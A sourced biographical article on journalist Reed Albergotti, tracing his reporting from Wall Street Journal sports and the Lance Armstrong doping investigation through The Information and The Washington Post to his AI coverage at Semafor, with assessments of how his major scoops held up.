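# Reed Albergotti: from sports reporting to covering AI companies for Semafor

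## The Wall Street Journal: sports, white-collar crime and the Lance Armstrong investigation

Reed Albergotti is an American journalist who reports on technology companies. Since 2022 he has worked for Semafor, a news outlet that launched that year, and many readers now see his name on stories about AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. He came to technology fairly late, after covering sports and legal affairs for most of his twelve years at The Wall Street Journal. He became known there for his reporting with his colleague Vanessa O'Connell on doping on Lance Armstrong's cycling team.

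The table lists his posts and the beat for each. A beat is the subject or set of companies a reporter is assigned to cover.

| Dates | Outlet | Post and beat |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 to about 2015 | The Wall Street Journal | Reporter: sports, white-collar crime, then Facebook and Silicon Valley |
| About 2015 to 2019 | The Information | Reporter: technology companies |
| From March 11, 2019 | The Washington Post | Reporter: consumer electronics, chiefly Apple |
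| From 2022 | Semafor | Founding technology editor |
| October 2026 | Semafor | First San Francisco bureau chief |

The 2015 date is approximate. It comes from the Post's hiring announcement, reprinted by Talking Biz News, which lists twelve years at the Journal and four at The Information.

### Sports, with an eye on the money

Albergotti grew up in Southern California and earned a journalism degree at San Diego State University, where he also played ice hockey and wrote a humor column for the student paper. He joined the Journal in 2003 and five years later was one of a small group of reporters who started its sports pages. In 2010 he began a humorous video series called "The Olympics: How Hard Can It Be?", in which he tried Olympic sports alongside athletes including the hockey goalie Martin Brodeur and the figure skater Sarah Hughes.

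Albergotti's written stories were often about contracts, construction and who controlled information. His author biography on Audible lists pieces on the Cincinnati Bengals' troubled stadium deal, game footage that the National Football League kept from its fans, and the luge track at the 2010 Vancouver Olympics, where the Georgian athlete Nodar Kumaritashvili died. In 2009 Albergotti broke the news of a secret 2007 deal between the golfer Tiger Woods and the National Enquirer that had protected Woods's public image.

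The same biography credits these stories with large effects, saying that the Los Angeles City Council changed its own stadium negotiations after the Bengals piece and that the NFL released the footage. It goes further on the luge track, saying that the commercial interests behind its construction were a cause of Kumaritashvili's death. Author biographies exist to sell books, so these claims need a second source. The claim about the Armstrong story can be checked against a detailed record, which does not support it well.

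By the time the Armstrong book appeared, Albergotti was covering white-collar crime. The Armstrong case involved both sports and white-collar crime. The United States Postal Service sponsored Armstrong's team, and federal investigators wanted to know whether riders who doped while claiming to be clean had defrauded the people paying them.

### The Landis emails, May 2010

Armstrong had recovered from testicular cancer, won the Tour de France seven times in a row from 1999 to 2005, and founded the Livestrong cancer charity. He had been accused of doping for most of that time. David Walsh of The Sunday Times in London had pursued the story for years and, with the French journalist Pierre Ballester, had published a book of evidence in 2004. In 2005 the French newspaper L'Équipe matched stored urine samples from the 1999 Tour to Armstrong and reported that he had used EPO, a drug that increases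 red blood cells so that more oxygen reaches the muscles. Armstrong denied the accusations and sued some of his accusers. The Journal began covering the story more than a decade after his first Tour win.

The Journal got into the story through Floyd Landis, a former teammate of Armstrong's. Landis had won the 2006 Tour, lost the title over a testosterone test, and spent years and a great deal of money maintaining his innocence. On April 30, 2010, he wrote to Steve Johnson, the head of USA Cycling, the sport's national governing body, admitting that he had doped and describing how the Postal team did it. According to *Floyd Landis comes clean, accuses Lance Armstrong* (Ruibal, 2010), someone sent several pieces of Landis's correspondence to reporters on May 19 through an online service that hides the sender's identity. The Journal was the first to report on the correspondence, in a story by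 Albergotti and O'Connell.

In the emails, Landis wrote that the team director, Johan Bruyneel, taught him to use testosterone patches in 2002. Landis said he once stayed in Armstrong's apartment in Girona, Spain, to make sure a power failure did not spoil the blood stored in a refrigerator there. In 2004, he wrote, the driver of the team bus faked engine trouble on a mountain road and stopped for about an hour while the whole team received transfusions. He also accused Armstrong of bribing a senior cycling official to hide a positive test in 2002.

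Armstrong answered the next day, before a stage of the Tour of California: "It's our word against his word. I like our word." Bruyneel called Landis an angry man who wanted to drag others down. Pat McQuaid, president of the UCI, cycling's world governing body, said Landis wanted revenge and had no proof.

McQuaid also said that he had received copies of the emails, so the documents were real and the Journal could safely report that Landis had made these accusations to officials. But the emails offered only Landis's word that the accusations were true, and he had lied about the same subject for four years. WBUR (2010), a Boston public radio station, noted that Landis had acknowledged having no evidence and that the charges might lead nowhere, though some of them seemed "marvelously precise."

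Later accounts tend to overstate the scoop, which made the accusations public but did not start the investigations. The Post's hiring announcement and the Audible biography both credit Albergotti with uncovering the emails, and the biography adds that the story "led to a two-year federal investigation." In Ruibal's account, a leaker sent the emails to several reporters, though the Journal may already have had a copy. O'Connell is the best source on the federal investigation. She told Chronogram, a magazine in New York's Hudson Valley, that a criminal investigation of a different team, Rock Racing, was already underway when Landis sent the emails, and that the investigators then turned to him. The United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) had started even earlier. Its science director heard a detailed account of the Postal team's doping from an associate of Landis on April 12, and its chief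 executive met Landis on April 20, a month before the Journal published anything.

### "Blood Brothers," July 2010

After the emails, the reporters needed to find out whether anyone would back Landis up. Albergotti and O'Connell interviewed Landis at length and published a long article, "Blood Brothers," on July 2, 2010, the day before the Tour de France began. Cycling Weekly's *Armstrong under fire as Landis allegations reach mainstream America* conceded that people who followed the sport on internet forums had heard similar things for years, but thought the article mattered anyway. A serious newspaper, subject to libel law, was now giving a date and a place for the alleged doping. Bruyneel had allegedly organized blood transfusions for Landis, Armstrong, George Hincapie and José Luis Rubiera on July 12, 2004, a rest day during the Tour.

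In the article, Landis said that the team sold bicycles supplied by its sponsor Trek, and that Bruyneel had told him the money paid for doping. Trek's general counsel, Robert Burns, confirmed to the Journal that the company knew team bikes were being sold, but said it did not know where the money went. David Clinger, a former rider, said on the record that a bike Armstrong had ridden could fetch $10,000 or $20,000. The claim that bikes were sold was therefore well supported, but the claim that the money paid for doping still depended on Landis.

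The Journal also cited three other former Postal riders, whom it did not name, for the wider claim that doping was common on the team. Tan, in *Brothers in arms now at arms*, a column written from the Tour, reported that one of the three admitted to doping himself, which gives his account some extra weight, since he gained nothing by saying so. MacMichael (2010), in *Lance Armstrong attacks "zero credibility" of latest Floyd Landis allegations*, thought these riders were what was most likely to worry Armstrong. A lawyer could attack Landis's credibility over his changing story, but witnesses without that history would be harder to dismiss. According to MacMichael, the Journal also reported that some former team members said they never saw any doping.

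The most serious details had the least support. According to the cycling press's accounts of the article, the hotel-room transfusions and the claim that Armstrong personally handed over testosterone patches came from Landis. The three riders described a culture of doping, which makes such events more likely but doesn't confirm any of them. Darach McQuaid, the UCI president's brother, asked on Twitter what concrete evidence justified the story. He was hardly neutral, but the question was fair, as the evidence in July 2010 consisted of testimony.

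Armstrong and Bruyneel had declined to comment before publication. Afterwards Armstrong issued a statement calling the article "full of false accusations" and Landis "a person with zero credibility" whose habit was "recanting tomorrow what he swears to today." He compared Landis to a carton of sour milk and said such stories always appeared on the eve of the Tour for publicity. Tan, who found Landis's account hard to dismiss as invention, also disliked the timing. The timing has no bearing on whether the transfusions happened, though it may well have been chosen to get attention. Cycling Weekly noted that Armstrong focused his reply on Landis and did not challenge the newspaper to produce its evidence.

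### How the story held up

For a year and a half the outcome was unclear. O'Connell told Chronogram that even in early 2012 people still believed Armstrong. The reporters at first "weren't 100 percent sure where it was headed," but once they had verified that Landis was telling the truth and that others backed his account, they knew the secret would come out eventually. On February 3, 2012, the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles dropped the criminal investigation, and "Blood Brothers" could still reasonably have been called unproven.

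USADA then resumed the case, interviewing most of its witnesses between March and June. Armstrong sued to stop it, but a federal judge dismissed the suit, and in August Armstrong announced that he would not contest the charges before arbitrators. In October 2012 the agency published its evidence in *Reasoned Decision of the United States Anti-Doping Agency on Disqualification and Ineligibility*. The evidence included sworn statements from more than two dozen witnesses, eleven of them former teammates of Armstrong, and bank and accounting records showing that he had paid more than $1 million to a Swiss company controlled by Michele Ferrari, the Italian doctor whom Landis had named. The agency concluded that the team had run the most extensive doping scheme yet revealed in professional sport.

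This strongly confirms what the Journal had reported, partly because much of the evidence does not depend on Landis. Seven eyewitnesses described doping on the team in 1998, four years before the events in his emails begin. The decision devotes a section to Armstrong's blood doping and EPO use at the 2004 Tour, the race at the center of "Blood Brothers," and describes transfusions in the team doctor's hotel room during the Tour as a regular practice. The agency's summary of the evidence lists testimony, payment records, emails and laboratory data rather than press reports, and the agency states that none of its evidence came from the federal investigation.

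Armstrong refused a hearing, so nobody cross-examined the witnesses, and the decision gives the case as the agency bringing the charges chose to present it. It also doesn't address everything in the Journal's article. The charges cover using, possessing, supplying and administering banned drugs and helping others to do so, and none depends on what the bike money paid for or on the parties with cocaine and strippers that Landis described. The decision supports the bribery claim in the original emails less well than the rest. The closest match among its headings is a "suspicious" EPO test, not a positive one, at the 2001 Tour of Switzerland, and Landis gave a different year.

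Armstrong removed most of the remaining doubt in January 2013, when he told Oprah Winfrey in a televised interview that he had used banned drugs and methods in all seven of his Tour victories. By then he had lost the titles. He did not explain how the scheme had worked or who had helped him hide it.

### *Wheelmen*

That gap led Albergotti and O'Connell to write *Wheelmen: Lance Armstrong, the Tour de France, and the Greatest Sports Conspiracy Ever*, published on October 15, 2013. *All the Peloton's Men*, a review in The Brooklyn Rail, says they drew on more than 100 interviews, mainly with people directly involved in the doping. (Chronogram says "hundreds", but the lower figure is safer.) They also used emails, financial records, court papers and grand jury testimony, some of it public and some leaked by confidential sources. They spoke with Armstrong several times.

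Albergotti and his co-author call the book a business story, about an enterprise that had become "too big to fail." Armstrong cheated, as many riders did, and the deception lasted because many people were making money from him and did not want to look into it. Sponsors such as Nike, Oakley and Trek backed each denial and kept him in their advertising. Officials were at best lax. Riders and staff usually had enough warning of a blood test for the team doctors to inject saline, which temporarily lowered the reading that would have exposed the doping. Albergotti and his co-author inferred that the UCI cared more about appearing to fight EPO than about stopping it.

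The evidence for this argument is weak in places. The book reports that Hein Verbruggen, president of the UCI for most of Armstrong's winning years, held a brokerage account at the firm of Thomas Weisel, the financier behind Armstrong's team, which is a plain conflict of interest. It then says that "it would have been easy" for the firm to let Verbruggen in on a lucrative share offering, but does not show that the firm did so. Betsy Andreu, the wife of a teammate, said she heard Armstrong tell a doctor in a hospital room in 1996 which drugs he had taken. Stephanie McIlvain, who was also present, worked for Armstrong's sponsor Oakley, as did her husband. According to the book, she said that an Oakley executive had called her husband into a meeting and warned that both of them would lose their jobs if she testified about what happened in the hospital room. If true, this is the book's clearest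 example of a sponsor protecting Armstrong's lie, but as presented it is her secondhand account of what the executive told her husband.

Albergotti had close personal ties to cycling. Bookreporter's *Reed Albergotti*, an author profile, describes his father as "a fanatic amateur cyclist" who directed the cycling competition at the 1984 Olympics, and Albergotti as an accomplished racer himself. He competed in New York at Category 2, one step below the top amateur rank. WUSF's *'Wheelmen' Exposes Doping Culture And The Armstrong 'Conspiracy'*, a write-up of the authors' interview on the radio program *Fresh Air*, shows how this background helped him. In the interview, he explains why eight strong teammates taking turns to block the wind, pedaling about 30 percent harder than the man behind them, could decide a three-week race. Doping the whole team therefore helped Armstrong personally, which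 an outsider might miss. Albergotti's background could also have biased him, since he might have gone easy on the sport's officials because his family organized races, or taken the cheating personally because he raced. The book's treatment of Verbruggen and the UCI counts against the first worry, but the second is harder to rule out, and some readers did find the book hostile to Armstrong.

Reviews were mostly good. Penguin Random House's *Wheelmen*, the publisher's promotional page, quotes praise from the Los Angeles Times, The Economist and others. Least Thing's *Wheelmen* (2014), a review on a sports blog, highly recommended the book but found that it "only partially succeeds" in keeping its focus on the wider conspiracy, because Armstrong is such a compelling villain. It also noted loose ends in the book, chiefly the help Armstrong received from well-connected political figures and the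 government's unexplained decision to drop the criminal case.

Canadian Cyclist's *Book Review* was less favorable. It praised the detail and called the account "very balanced," but found little that was not already public and thought the speculation about Armstrong's motives and feelings was awkward. The reviewer also disputed the subtitle, thinking the book's own evidence showed Armstrong as a symptom of a sport, an industry, a press and a public that refused to see a problem, rather than as a mastermind. The authors describe their argument in similar terms, so the disagreement may be mostly about the subtitle.

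The harshest comments came from anonymous readers. In *Book Review*, a thread on a triathlon forum, a poster called Spot complained of bias and small factual errors, such as crediting Hawaiian lifeguards with starting triathlon. Spot also suspected that the authors were retaliating against Armstrong for refusing them an interview, but this conflicts with other accounts, which mention several conversations. Another poster listed wrong dates and said the book reported that the rider Tyler Hamilton was caught for EPO, when the offense was a transfusion. Forum posts are weak evidence, and nobody in the thread disputed the book's main findings.

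Albergotti and O'Connell shared a National Headliner Award and a New York Press Club award for their coverage, and they deserve equal credit for the investigation. Neither claimed to have been early to the story. When asked on *Fresh Air* how Armstrong had lasted so long, Albergotti said that there had been a scandal every year and that people, including the "mainstream media", had ignored the evidence.

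### Facebook, 2013 to 2015

In October 2013, the month the book came out, Albergotti moved to San Francisco to cover Facebook and Silicon Valley for the Journal. His largest story that can be traced from this period broke the following summer. Facebook had published a study with researchers at Cornell University, for which it altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users for a week in 2012 without telling them. Software classified posts as positive or negative by the words in them and withheld some, so the researchers could test whether the mood of what people read affected their own. Many users were furious when they found out.

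Albergotti wrote at least two articles on Facebook's mood study. One, written with Elizabeth Dwoskin, dealt with the ethical questions and is listed among the sources in *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014) on The Laboratorium, a blog that tracked the controversy. In the other, excerpted in beSpacific's *Facebook Experiments Had Few Limits*, he reported that the mood study was one of hundreds of tests Facebook's data science group had run since 2007, with little oversight. In a 2010 test, the group measured how political messages sent to 61 million people affected voting.

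Albergotti discussed the story on television that week, while it was still developing. In PBS NewsHour's *Facebook's psychological study ends testing users' trust*, Judy Woodruff asked whether Facebook had raised any ethical questions internally. He said no, but cited a Cornell statement about the university's own obligations. When she asked again, he answered more carefully that Facebook said it had an internal review process and admitted the process had been less rigorous in 2012, but had not yet explained how it worked, though the Journal was pressing it to. He was more exact about the law, explaining that federal rules on informed consent apply to institutions that take federal money, such as Cornell, but mostly do not apply to private companies. He also relayed Facebook's explanation that it wanted to test the popular theory that seeing friends' happy posts makes people feel worse about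 their own lives.

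## The Information and The Washington Post: reporting on technology companies

Albergotti left the Journal around 2015 for The Information, a subscription news site about the technology business, so the public often learned of his biggest stories there through other outlets' summaries.

At The Information, Albergotti mostly covered start-ups and hardware makers. When The Washington Post hired him in 2019, its editors singled out his work on Magic Leap, a secretive and well-funded start-up, and on Nest, which makes smart home devices. His author page at The Information also lists a story with Alfred Lee about a fall in Magic Leap's stock and one with Tom Dotan about the failure of Spectacles, Snap's camera glasses. On his own, he reported that the gadget maker Jawbone had been late paying its employees.

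His two most influential stories at The Information were about powerful men and the women they dealt with at work. The Post's editors wrote in their hiring announcement that one led to a new California law and that the other "eventually led" Google's employees to walk out. Both claims have some basis, but they give Albergotti more credit than the evidence supports.

### Justin Caldbeck and Binary Capital

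Venture capital firms collect money from large investors, called limited partners, and put it into young companies. Justin Caldbeck and Jonathan Teo founded one such firm, Binary Capital, in San Francisco in 2014. By June 2017 it was managing a first fund of $125 million, had raised $175 million for a second, and was about to add roughly $75 million more.

Jessica Lessin, the editor of The Information, recalled in a column for the site that Albergotti walked into her office and asked her and the managing editor, Martin Peers, if they had heard of a guy named Caldbeck. The story ran four months later, on June 22, 2017. In it, six women accused Caldbeck of unwanted advances, and three agreed to be named. Niniane Wang, an engineer who had helped create Google Desktop, said he tried to sleep with her while informally recruiting her for a job. Susan Ho said that while he was considering an investment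 in Journy, her travel company, he texted her in the middle of the night to suggest meeting up. Her co-founder, Leiti Hsu, said he groped her under a table at a Manhattan hotel bar.

Rumors about Caldbeck were circulating before Albergotti reported on them. According to The Daily Beast, allegations against Caldbeck had appeared on an anonymous app in 2014. In Axios' *Silicon Valley's sexist swamp*, a rival reporter described hearing the year before that Caldbeck's behavior was an "open secret" among some women investors and founders. The reporter found two founders with similar accounts of their own, but both wanted to stay anonymous, so the reporter felt unable to publish until Albergotti did.

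Albergotti's main achievement was getting three women to put their names to their accounts. Griffith (2017) explained in *Justin Caldbeck and Silicon Valley's 'Open Secrets'* that readers are more likely to believe a woman who gives her name, because she takes a serious professional risk, and that other journalists can cover her accusation more easily. Griffith added that earlier accusations had no real consequences for the men involved unless a lawsuit came with them. Founders also had fewer places to complain than employees did because, as the Los Angeles Times' *Another sexual harassment scandal in the tech world* pointed out, they did not work for Binary and so could not go to its human resources department.

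Other people deserve some of the credit. Hsu told the Los Angeles Times that the women had been inspired by Susan Fowler, an engineer who had published an account of sexism at Uber four months earlier. Wang also did a lot of the work. In *Niniane Wang* (Entis, 2017), she describes spending 100 hours on the case before and after publication, gathering evidence, building a timeline, contacting Binary's investors and encouraging other women to go on the record.

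Wang said openly that her aim was "to get a predator out of a position of power." A source who wants a particular result and helps find other sources can skew a story, but this one had a fair amount of independent support. The two founders who spoke to Axios gave similar accounts, and a third woman, Lindsay Meyer, later told The New York Times that Caldbeck had groped and kissed her. The Information also reported that Lightspeed, his previous firm, had agreed to remove him from a company's board after its female chief executive complained. However, Axios found some women founders who had had no such experiences with him.

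### Caldbeck's response

Axios' *Binary Capital's terrible, horrible, no good, very bad weekend* (2017) describes a note Caldbeck sent in May to the companies Binary had invested in, telling them that The Information was preparing a story "alleging untrue things about my personal conduct." When the story ran, it included his denial. He objected to "attacks on my character" and said he had always had respectful relationships with female founders. StrictlyVC's *June 30, 2017* (2017) quotes Binary's response that he had "occasionally dated or flirted with women he met in a professional capacity."

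Shortly after publication, Caldbeck texted Albergotti an obscenity and added, "Our lawyers will be in touch." He later apologized for the message, according to Lessin.

Wang told a conference in July that Caldbeck had been "very litigious and threatening" and that Albergotti had been afraid. On July 27 Caldbeck's lawyer wrote to Wang demanding that she stop making such statements. Lessin told BuzzFeed News, for *Disgraced Venture Capitalist Justin Caldbeck Threatened Legal Action*, that Caldbeck had not personally threatened Albergotti before the story ran. The Information had heard that Binary told its investors it would defend itself, and expected a fight. Lessin's answer is probably right, since she had good reason to make the reporting sound braver, and accounts of the story are better without the claim that he made threats before publication.

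On Friday, June 23, about a day after his public denial, Caldbeck apologized and took an indefinite leave of absence, and Binary postponed raising the extra $75 million. Matt Mazzeo, who had just joined as a third partner, quit on Sunday, June 25, and Caldbeck left the firm for good soon afterwards. Two companies led by women asked Binary to give up its role on their boards.

Teo, who said he had trusted his partner, also offered to resign. The limited partners disagreed about whether he shared the blame. StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, reported that nearly all the chief executives in Binary's portfolio had prepared or obtained legal papers to buy back their shares unless Teo left. The limited partners accepted his resignation on June 29, a week after the story appeared.

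McBride (2018) reported in *Binary Capital Hands Over Fund to Lerer Hippeau After Sexual Misconduct Claims* that most of the second fund's $175 million was unspent when Caldbeck resigned and the investors voted to suspend operations. Lerer Hippeau, a New York venture firm, took over the first fund's investments in March 2018.

The main findings held up well, though no court tested them. Caldbeck apologized for his behavior without addressing each woman's account. In a letter, his lawyer still disputed "a number of the specific allegations" but acknowledged that making Wang uncomfortable was wrong. Caldbeck had not sued Wang when BuzzFeed News reported on the letter that summer.

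### The California law

The Post's editors were referring to Senate Bill 224, which the governor approved on September 30, 2018. California already allowed people to sue for sexual harassment within a business, service or professional relationship. According to the *SB 224 (Jackson) Fact Sheet* (2018) from Equal Rights Advocates, one of the bill's sponsors, the bill added investors, elected officials, lobbyists, directors and producers to the law's list of examples. The sponsors presented the change as a clarification, but Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, thought there had been a real gap, particularly where an investor harassed an employee of a company the investor had funded.

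Hannah-Beth Jackson, the state senator who wrote the bill, was inspired by a different article, according to Ogletree Deakins. She named The New York Times' *Women in Tech Speak Frankly on Culture of Harassment*, published on June 30, 2017, eight days after Albergotti's story. The Times noted that the women in its article had come forward after The Information's report on Caldbeck, so Albergotti's story probably contributed to the law indirectly.

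It would be fairer to say that Albergotti's story helped start the run of reporting behind the bill than that it "led to" the law, because other events also contributed. When Jackson announced the bill in August 2017, in a statement carried by Edhat, she cited reports in which dozens of women entrepreneurs described harassment by investors. By the time it became law, the bill also covered Hollywood and the state capitol, and Jackson credited the #MeToo movement with raising awareness.

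### Google's executives and the 2018 walkout

On November 28, 2017, Albergotti reported why Andy Rubin, the creator of the Android phone software, had left Google three years earlier. Rubin had appeared to leave by choice. According to the story's opening, quoted by Gruber (2017) on the blog Daring Fireball, he left shortly after an internal investigation found that he had had an inappropriate relationship with a subordinate. The story's three unnamed sources said the investigation began after a woman in Rubin's Android division complained to human resources, according to Engadget's *Andy Rubin reportedly left Google after 'inappropriate' relationship* (2017).

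Rubin's spokesman, Mike Sitrick, replied that any relationship Rubin had at Google was consensual. According to Gizmodo, he also said that Google had never told Rubin he had engaged in misconduct. Reuters could not independently confirm the story, but this is common with scoops about confidential investigations and is weak evidence for or against it.

Rubin also took a leave of absence from Essential, his new phone company, though the timing is unclear. Staff learned of the leave on Monday, the day before the story ran, and Lessin wrote on Twitter that Rubin was taking it "after we asked him questions about this story." A spokeswoman for Essential said in a statement carried by NDTV that he had asked the board for leave earlier in November to deal with personal matters. Both accounts could be true, since The Information had contacted Rubin's spokesman before publication. The order of events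 suggests, but doesn't prove, that the questions prompted the leave.

Albergotti followed this with a second exclusive for The Information, "Google Reckoning With History of Interoffice Romance by Top Execs." According to Business Insider, the first reports of a relationship between David Drummond, the chief legal officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and a woman on his legal team appeared the same month.

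Eleven months later, on October 25, 2018, The New York Times published a more damaging account by Daisuke Wakabayashi and Katie Benner. They reported that Google had paid Rubin $90 million when he left, although its investigation had found credible a woman's complaint that he pressured her into oral sex in a hotel room in 2013. Rubin denies her allegation. The Times account supported Albergotti's central claim that an internal investigation led to Rubin's departure, but the woman's allegation was more serious than the phrase "inappropriate relationship" had suggested.

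On November 1, employees walked out of Google offices in 50 cities. Organizers put participation at about 20% of the company's workforce, according to Fortune (2018), which traced the movement to the Times's report of the $90 million payment. Shareholders who sued Alphabet's leaders gave a similar explanation in their *Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2019), which presents only their side of the case. They argued that employees were angry that accused executives left with millions while the company fired lower-ranking staff without severance.

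The payment was first reported in October 2018. The day before the walkout, Meyer (2018) wrote in *Sundar Pichai's Sexual Misconduct Minefield* that Google's protection of Rubin had gone unreported until the Times story. Albergotti's reporting had been public for almost a year without causing a protest on that scale. It was the first to connect Rubin's exit to an investigation and probably contributed to the walkout, but the Times story set it off.

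The shareholders also used the 2017 story against Alphabet's board, which the Post's editors did not mention. They argued that the directors failed to be open about Rubin even after The Information had reported on the investigation. Drummond left at the end of January 2020 without severance. Axios' *David Drummond is out at Alphabet* (2020) reports that he left during an internal investigation into his own workplace relationships and his handling of complaints, including one against Rubin.

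### Apple and The Washington Post

At the Post, Albergotti's editors wanted him to cover Apple and other device makers, as well as the workers whose livelihoods depended on how and where these companies made their products.

In 2019 he wrote about documents from Apple's legal fight with Qualcomm, a maker of phone chips. In 2021 he wrote about Apple's bug bounty program, which pays outside researchers who report security flaws. That August he profiled Philip Agre, a former AI researcher. The profile was an early example of his writing touching on AI.

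Biographies of Albergotti from his years at Semafor list a George Polk Award, an American journalism prize. This is most likely the 2021 award for technology reporting. According to Long Island University's *Past George Polk Award Winners*, it went to "The Pegasus Project," which the Post produced with the American arm of The Guardian and a journalists' network called Forbidden Stories. The series dealt with the use of an Israeli company's spyware against the phones of politicians, reporters and activists. The university names no individual reporters, so if this is the award in the biographies, it honored a large joint project and is much weaker evidence about Albergotti's own work than a prize given to him by name would be.

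## Semafor from 2022: how the AI beat began

In 2022 Albergotti left the Post and its Apple beat for Semafor, a start-up that had not yet published anything. Its founders, who are not related, were Ben Smith, formerly the media columnist at The New York Times, and Justin Smith, formerly chief executive of Bloomberg Media. *Semafor news site makes its debut, intent on reinventing news* (Bauder, 2022) reports that they had raised $25 million and hired more than 50 people by the time the site went live on October 18.

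Semafor hired Albergotti to oversee its technology coverage, Talking Biz News reported. He also wrote Semafor Tech, a twice-weekly newsletter, with the reporter Louise Matsakis. His launch-day story revealed that an accident at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had injured a technician, according to an Associated Press report carried by TribLive.

### From Twitter to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, six weeks after Semafor's launch. A few days earlier, the newsletter's Black Friday edition was still focused on Twitter. It included an interview in which Albergotti asked why the service had not crashed after Elon Musk's layoffs.

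By December 14, ChatGPT was the lead story. Albergotti and Matsakis (2022) wrote that they had set out to show how the technology behind ChatGPT was changing content moderation but found that it mostly wasn't. The Microsoft scoop followed on January 9. On January 27, the newsletter led with the roughly 1,000 contractors OpenAI had quietly hired, and a week later with complaints that ChatGPT was politically biased. On the newsletter's sign-up page, Semafor later promised "the people, the money and the ideas in AI."

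ChatGPT's success probably turned Albergotti's general technology beat into an AI beat. This is a fairly safe inference from the dates, since the change began within two weeks of ChatGPT's release and took about two months. PR Daily's *The Friday Reporter*, a notice for a podcast interview with Albergotti, mentions his "scoops on AI" but not how he came to the subject.

### The Semafor article format

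Semafor divides its articles into labeled parts, a layout it calls the "Semaform." Smith (2022) explained the layout on launch day in *Welcome to Semafor*, writing that readers know reporters have opinions but want them kept apart from the facts. Gina Chua, the executive editor, similarly told Reuters, in an interview carried by Lincoln Daily News, that some readers cannot tell facts from analysis.

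The Microsoft story used four of the labels. The other two in this table come from Albergotti's article about Musk and OpenAI that March.

| Label | What goes there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The Scoop (or The News) | The reported facts | Microsoft is in talks to invest $10 billion in OpenAI |
| Know More | Further facts and background | How OpenAI raised money after Musk left |
| Reed's view | The reporter's signed opinion | The investment "isn't much of a gamble" for Microsoft |
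| Room for Disagreement | An argument against that opinion | OpenAI will probably face fierce competition |
| The View From | Another perspective | A passage by ChatGPT, in the voice of a Wall Street analyst |
| Notable | Links to other outlets' work | Earlier magazine articles on OpenAI and Altman |

Columbia Journalism Review described the first part as the place for a story's "undisputed facts". That description is too strong for a scoop from unnamed sources, which the company it covers may well dispute. The labels separate reporting from opinion, but readers still have to judge how good the reporting is.

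The ChatGPT passage is stranger because it describes the Microsoft deal as done and adds made-up "incredible results" from it, in a news article about the company that makes ChatGPT. The label identifies the source of the text, but the passage adds no information.

The format also has Albergotti break news about a company and give a signed opinion of it on the same page, so readers can see which way he leans and allow for it. But he depends on people at these companies to keep talking to him, and a reporter who has publicly praised a deal has some reason to keep thinking well of it. Room for Disagreement is meant to help with this, but the reporter writes it too, and it doesn't always appear. The Musk article has none, although its opinion section speculates about Musk's motives.

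### Microsoft's $10 billion

Albergotti wrote the Microsoft story with Liz Hoffman, who had come to Semafor from The Wall Street Journal. According to Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023), Microsoft and some venture capital firms were in talks to invest in OpenAI at a valuation of $29 billion, including the new investment. Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment. After that, it would hold 49% of the company, other investors another 49%, and OpenAI's nonprofit parent 2%. The cap on profits would vary by investor group.

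The story relied on unnamed sources and on documents sent to prospective investors in recent weeks. The documents set out only a plan, with a target of closing the deal by the end of 2022. The reporters did not know if the deal was final, and warned that the terms and the amount could change or that the deal might not happen. They also did not know whether OpenAI's spending on Microsoft's cloud computing would count toward paying Microsoft back. Both companies declined to comment.

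Fortune confirmed the main figure the next day. In *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say*, Mathews and Kahn (2023) cited their own sources for an investment of "up to $10 billion." They cited Semafor for the 75% and 49% shares, so their article does not independently confirm them. They disagreed with Semafor about the $29 billion valuation, which they tied to a separate sale of shares by OpenAI employees and other insiders that the Journal had reported first.

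On January 23 Microsoft announced a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment." *Microsoft announces new multi-billion dollar investment in ChatGPT creator OpenAI* (Capelouto, 2023) noted that the company gave no exact amount. The announcement therefore confirmed a deal but not the $10 billion figure.

Much better evidence came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a ruling that followed a hearing in January 2026, sets out the undisputed facts, including Microsoft's agreement in January 2023 to invest $10 billion. In return, Microsoft could take out up to $60 billion, a limit that would rise by 20% a year from 2025. The scoop was therefore right about the amount and the existence of a profit cap.

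The ruling describes Microsoft's rights only in terms of that cap and does not mention the 75% share or the 49% stake, for which Semafor's reporting is still the main source. The ruling also lists a $2 billion investment from March 2021. Semafor's story mentioned only the $1 billion from 2019, so it understated how much Microsoft had already invested.

These terms no longer apply. OpenAI converted its business arm in October 2025, leaving Microsoft with 27% and the nonprofit with 26%, according to The Next Web. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that the restructuring also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns.

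Albergotti argued that Microsoft was risking little because OpenAI would spend most of the money on Microsoft's own cloud services. Microsoft's leaders were just as confident. GeekWire reports that a memo to the company's board that same month projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. Albergotti's opinion has held up, as Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $230 billion on paper at the $852 billion valuation OpenAI had reached by May 2026.

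### Musk's attempt to take over OpenAI

The second scoop began when Albergotti read Musk's tweets complaining about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a business and started asking what was behind them, according to the newsletter of March 24, 2023 (Albergotti and Matsakis, 2023). The story "wasn't easy to get," Albergotti wrote, because many people in the industry were afraid of Musk.

The article, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023), cites eight people familiar with the events and names none of them. They said that in early 2018 Musk told Sam Altman, a fellow founder, that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google, and proposed to take control and run it himself. Altman and the other founders refused. Musk left the board that February and stopped paying, having given $100 million of the roughly $1 billion he had promised. OpenAI then needed money and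 created a for-profit arm in 2019, in which Altman took no equity, meaning no ownership share. (The Information had reported the point about equity first, and Semafor's web version credits it.)

OpenAI declined to comment, and Musk did not reply to questions. The article describes what OpenAI's employees thought of Musk's farewell speech, which suggests that several of the eight sources worked there. It does not say so, and readers in 2023 could not tell how many of the sources sided with Altman.

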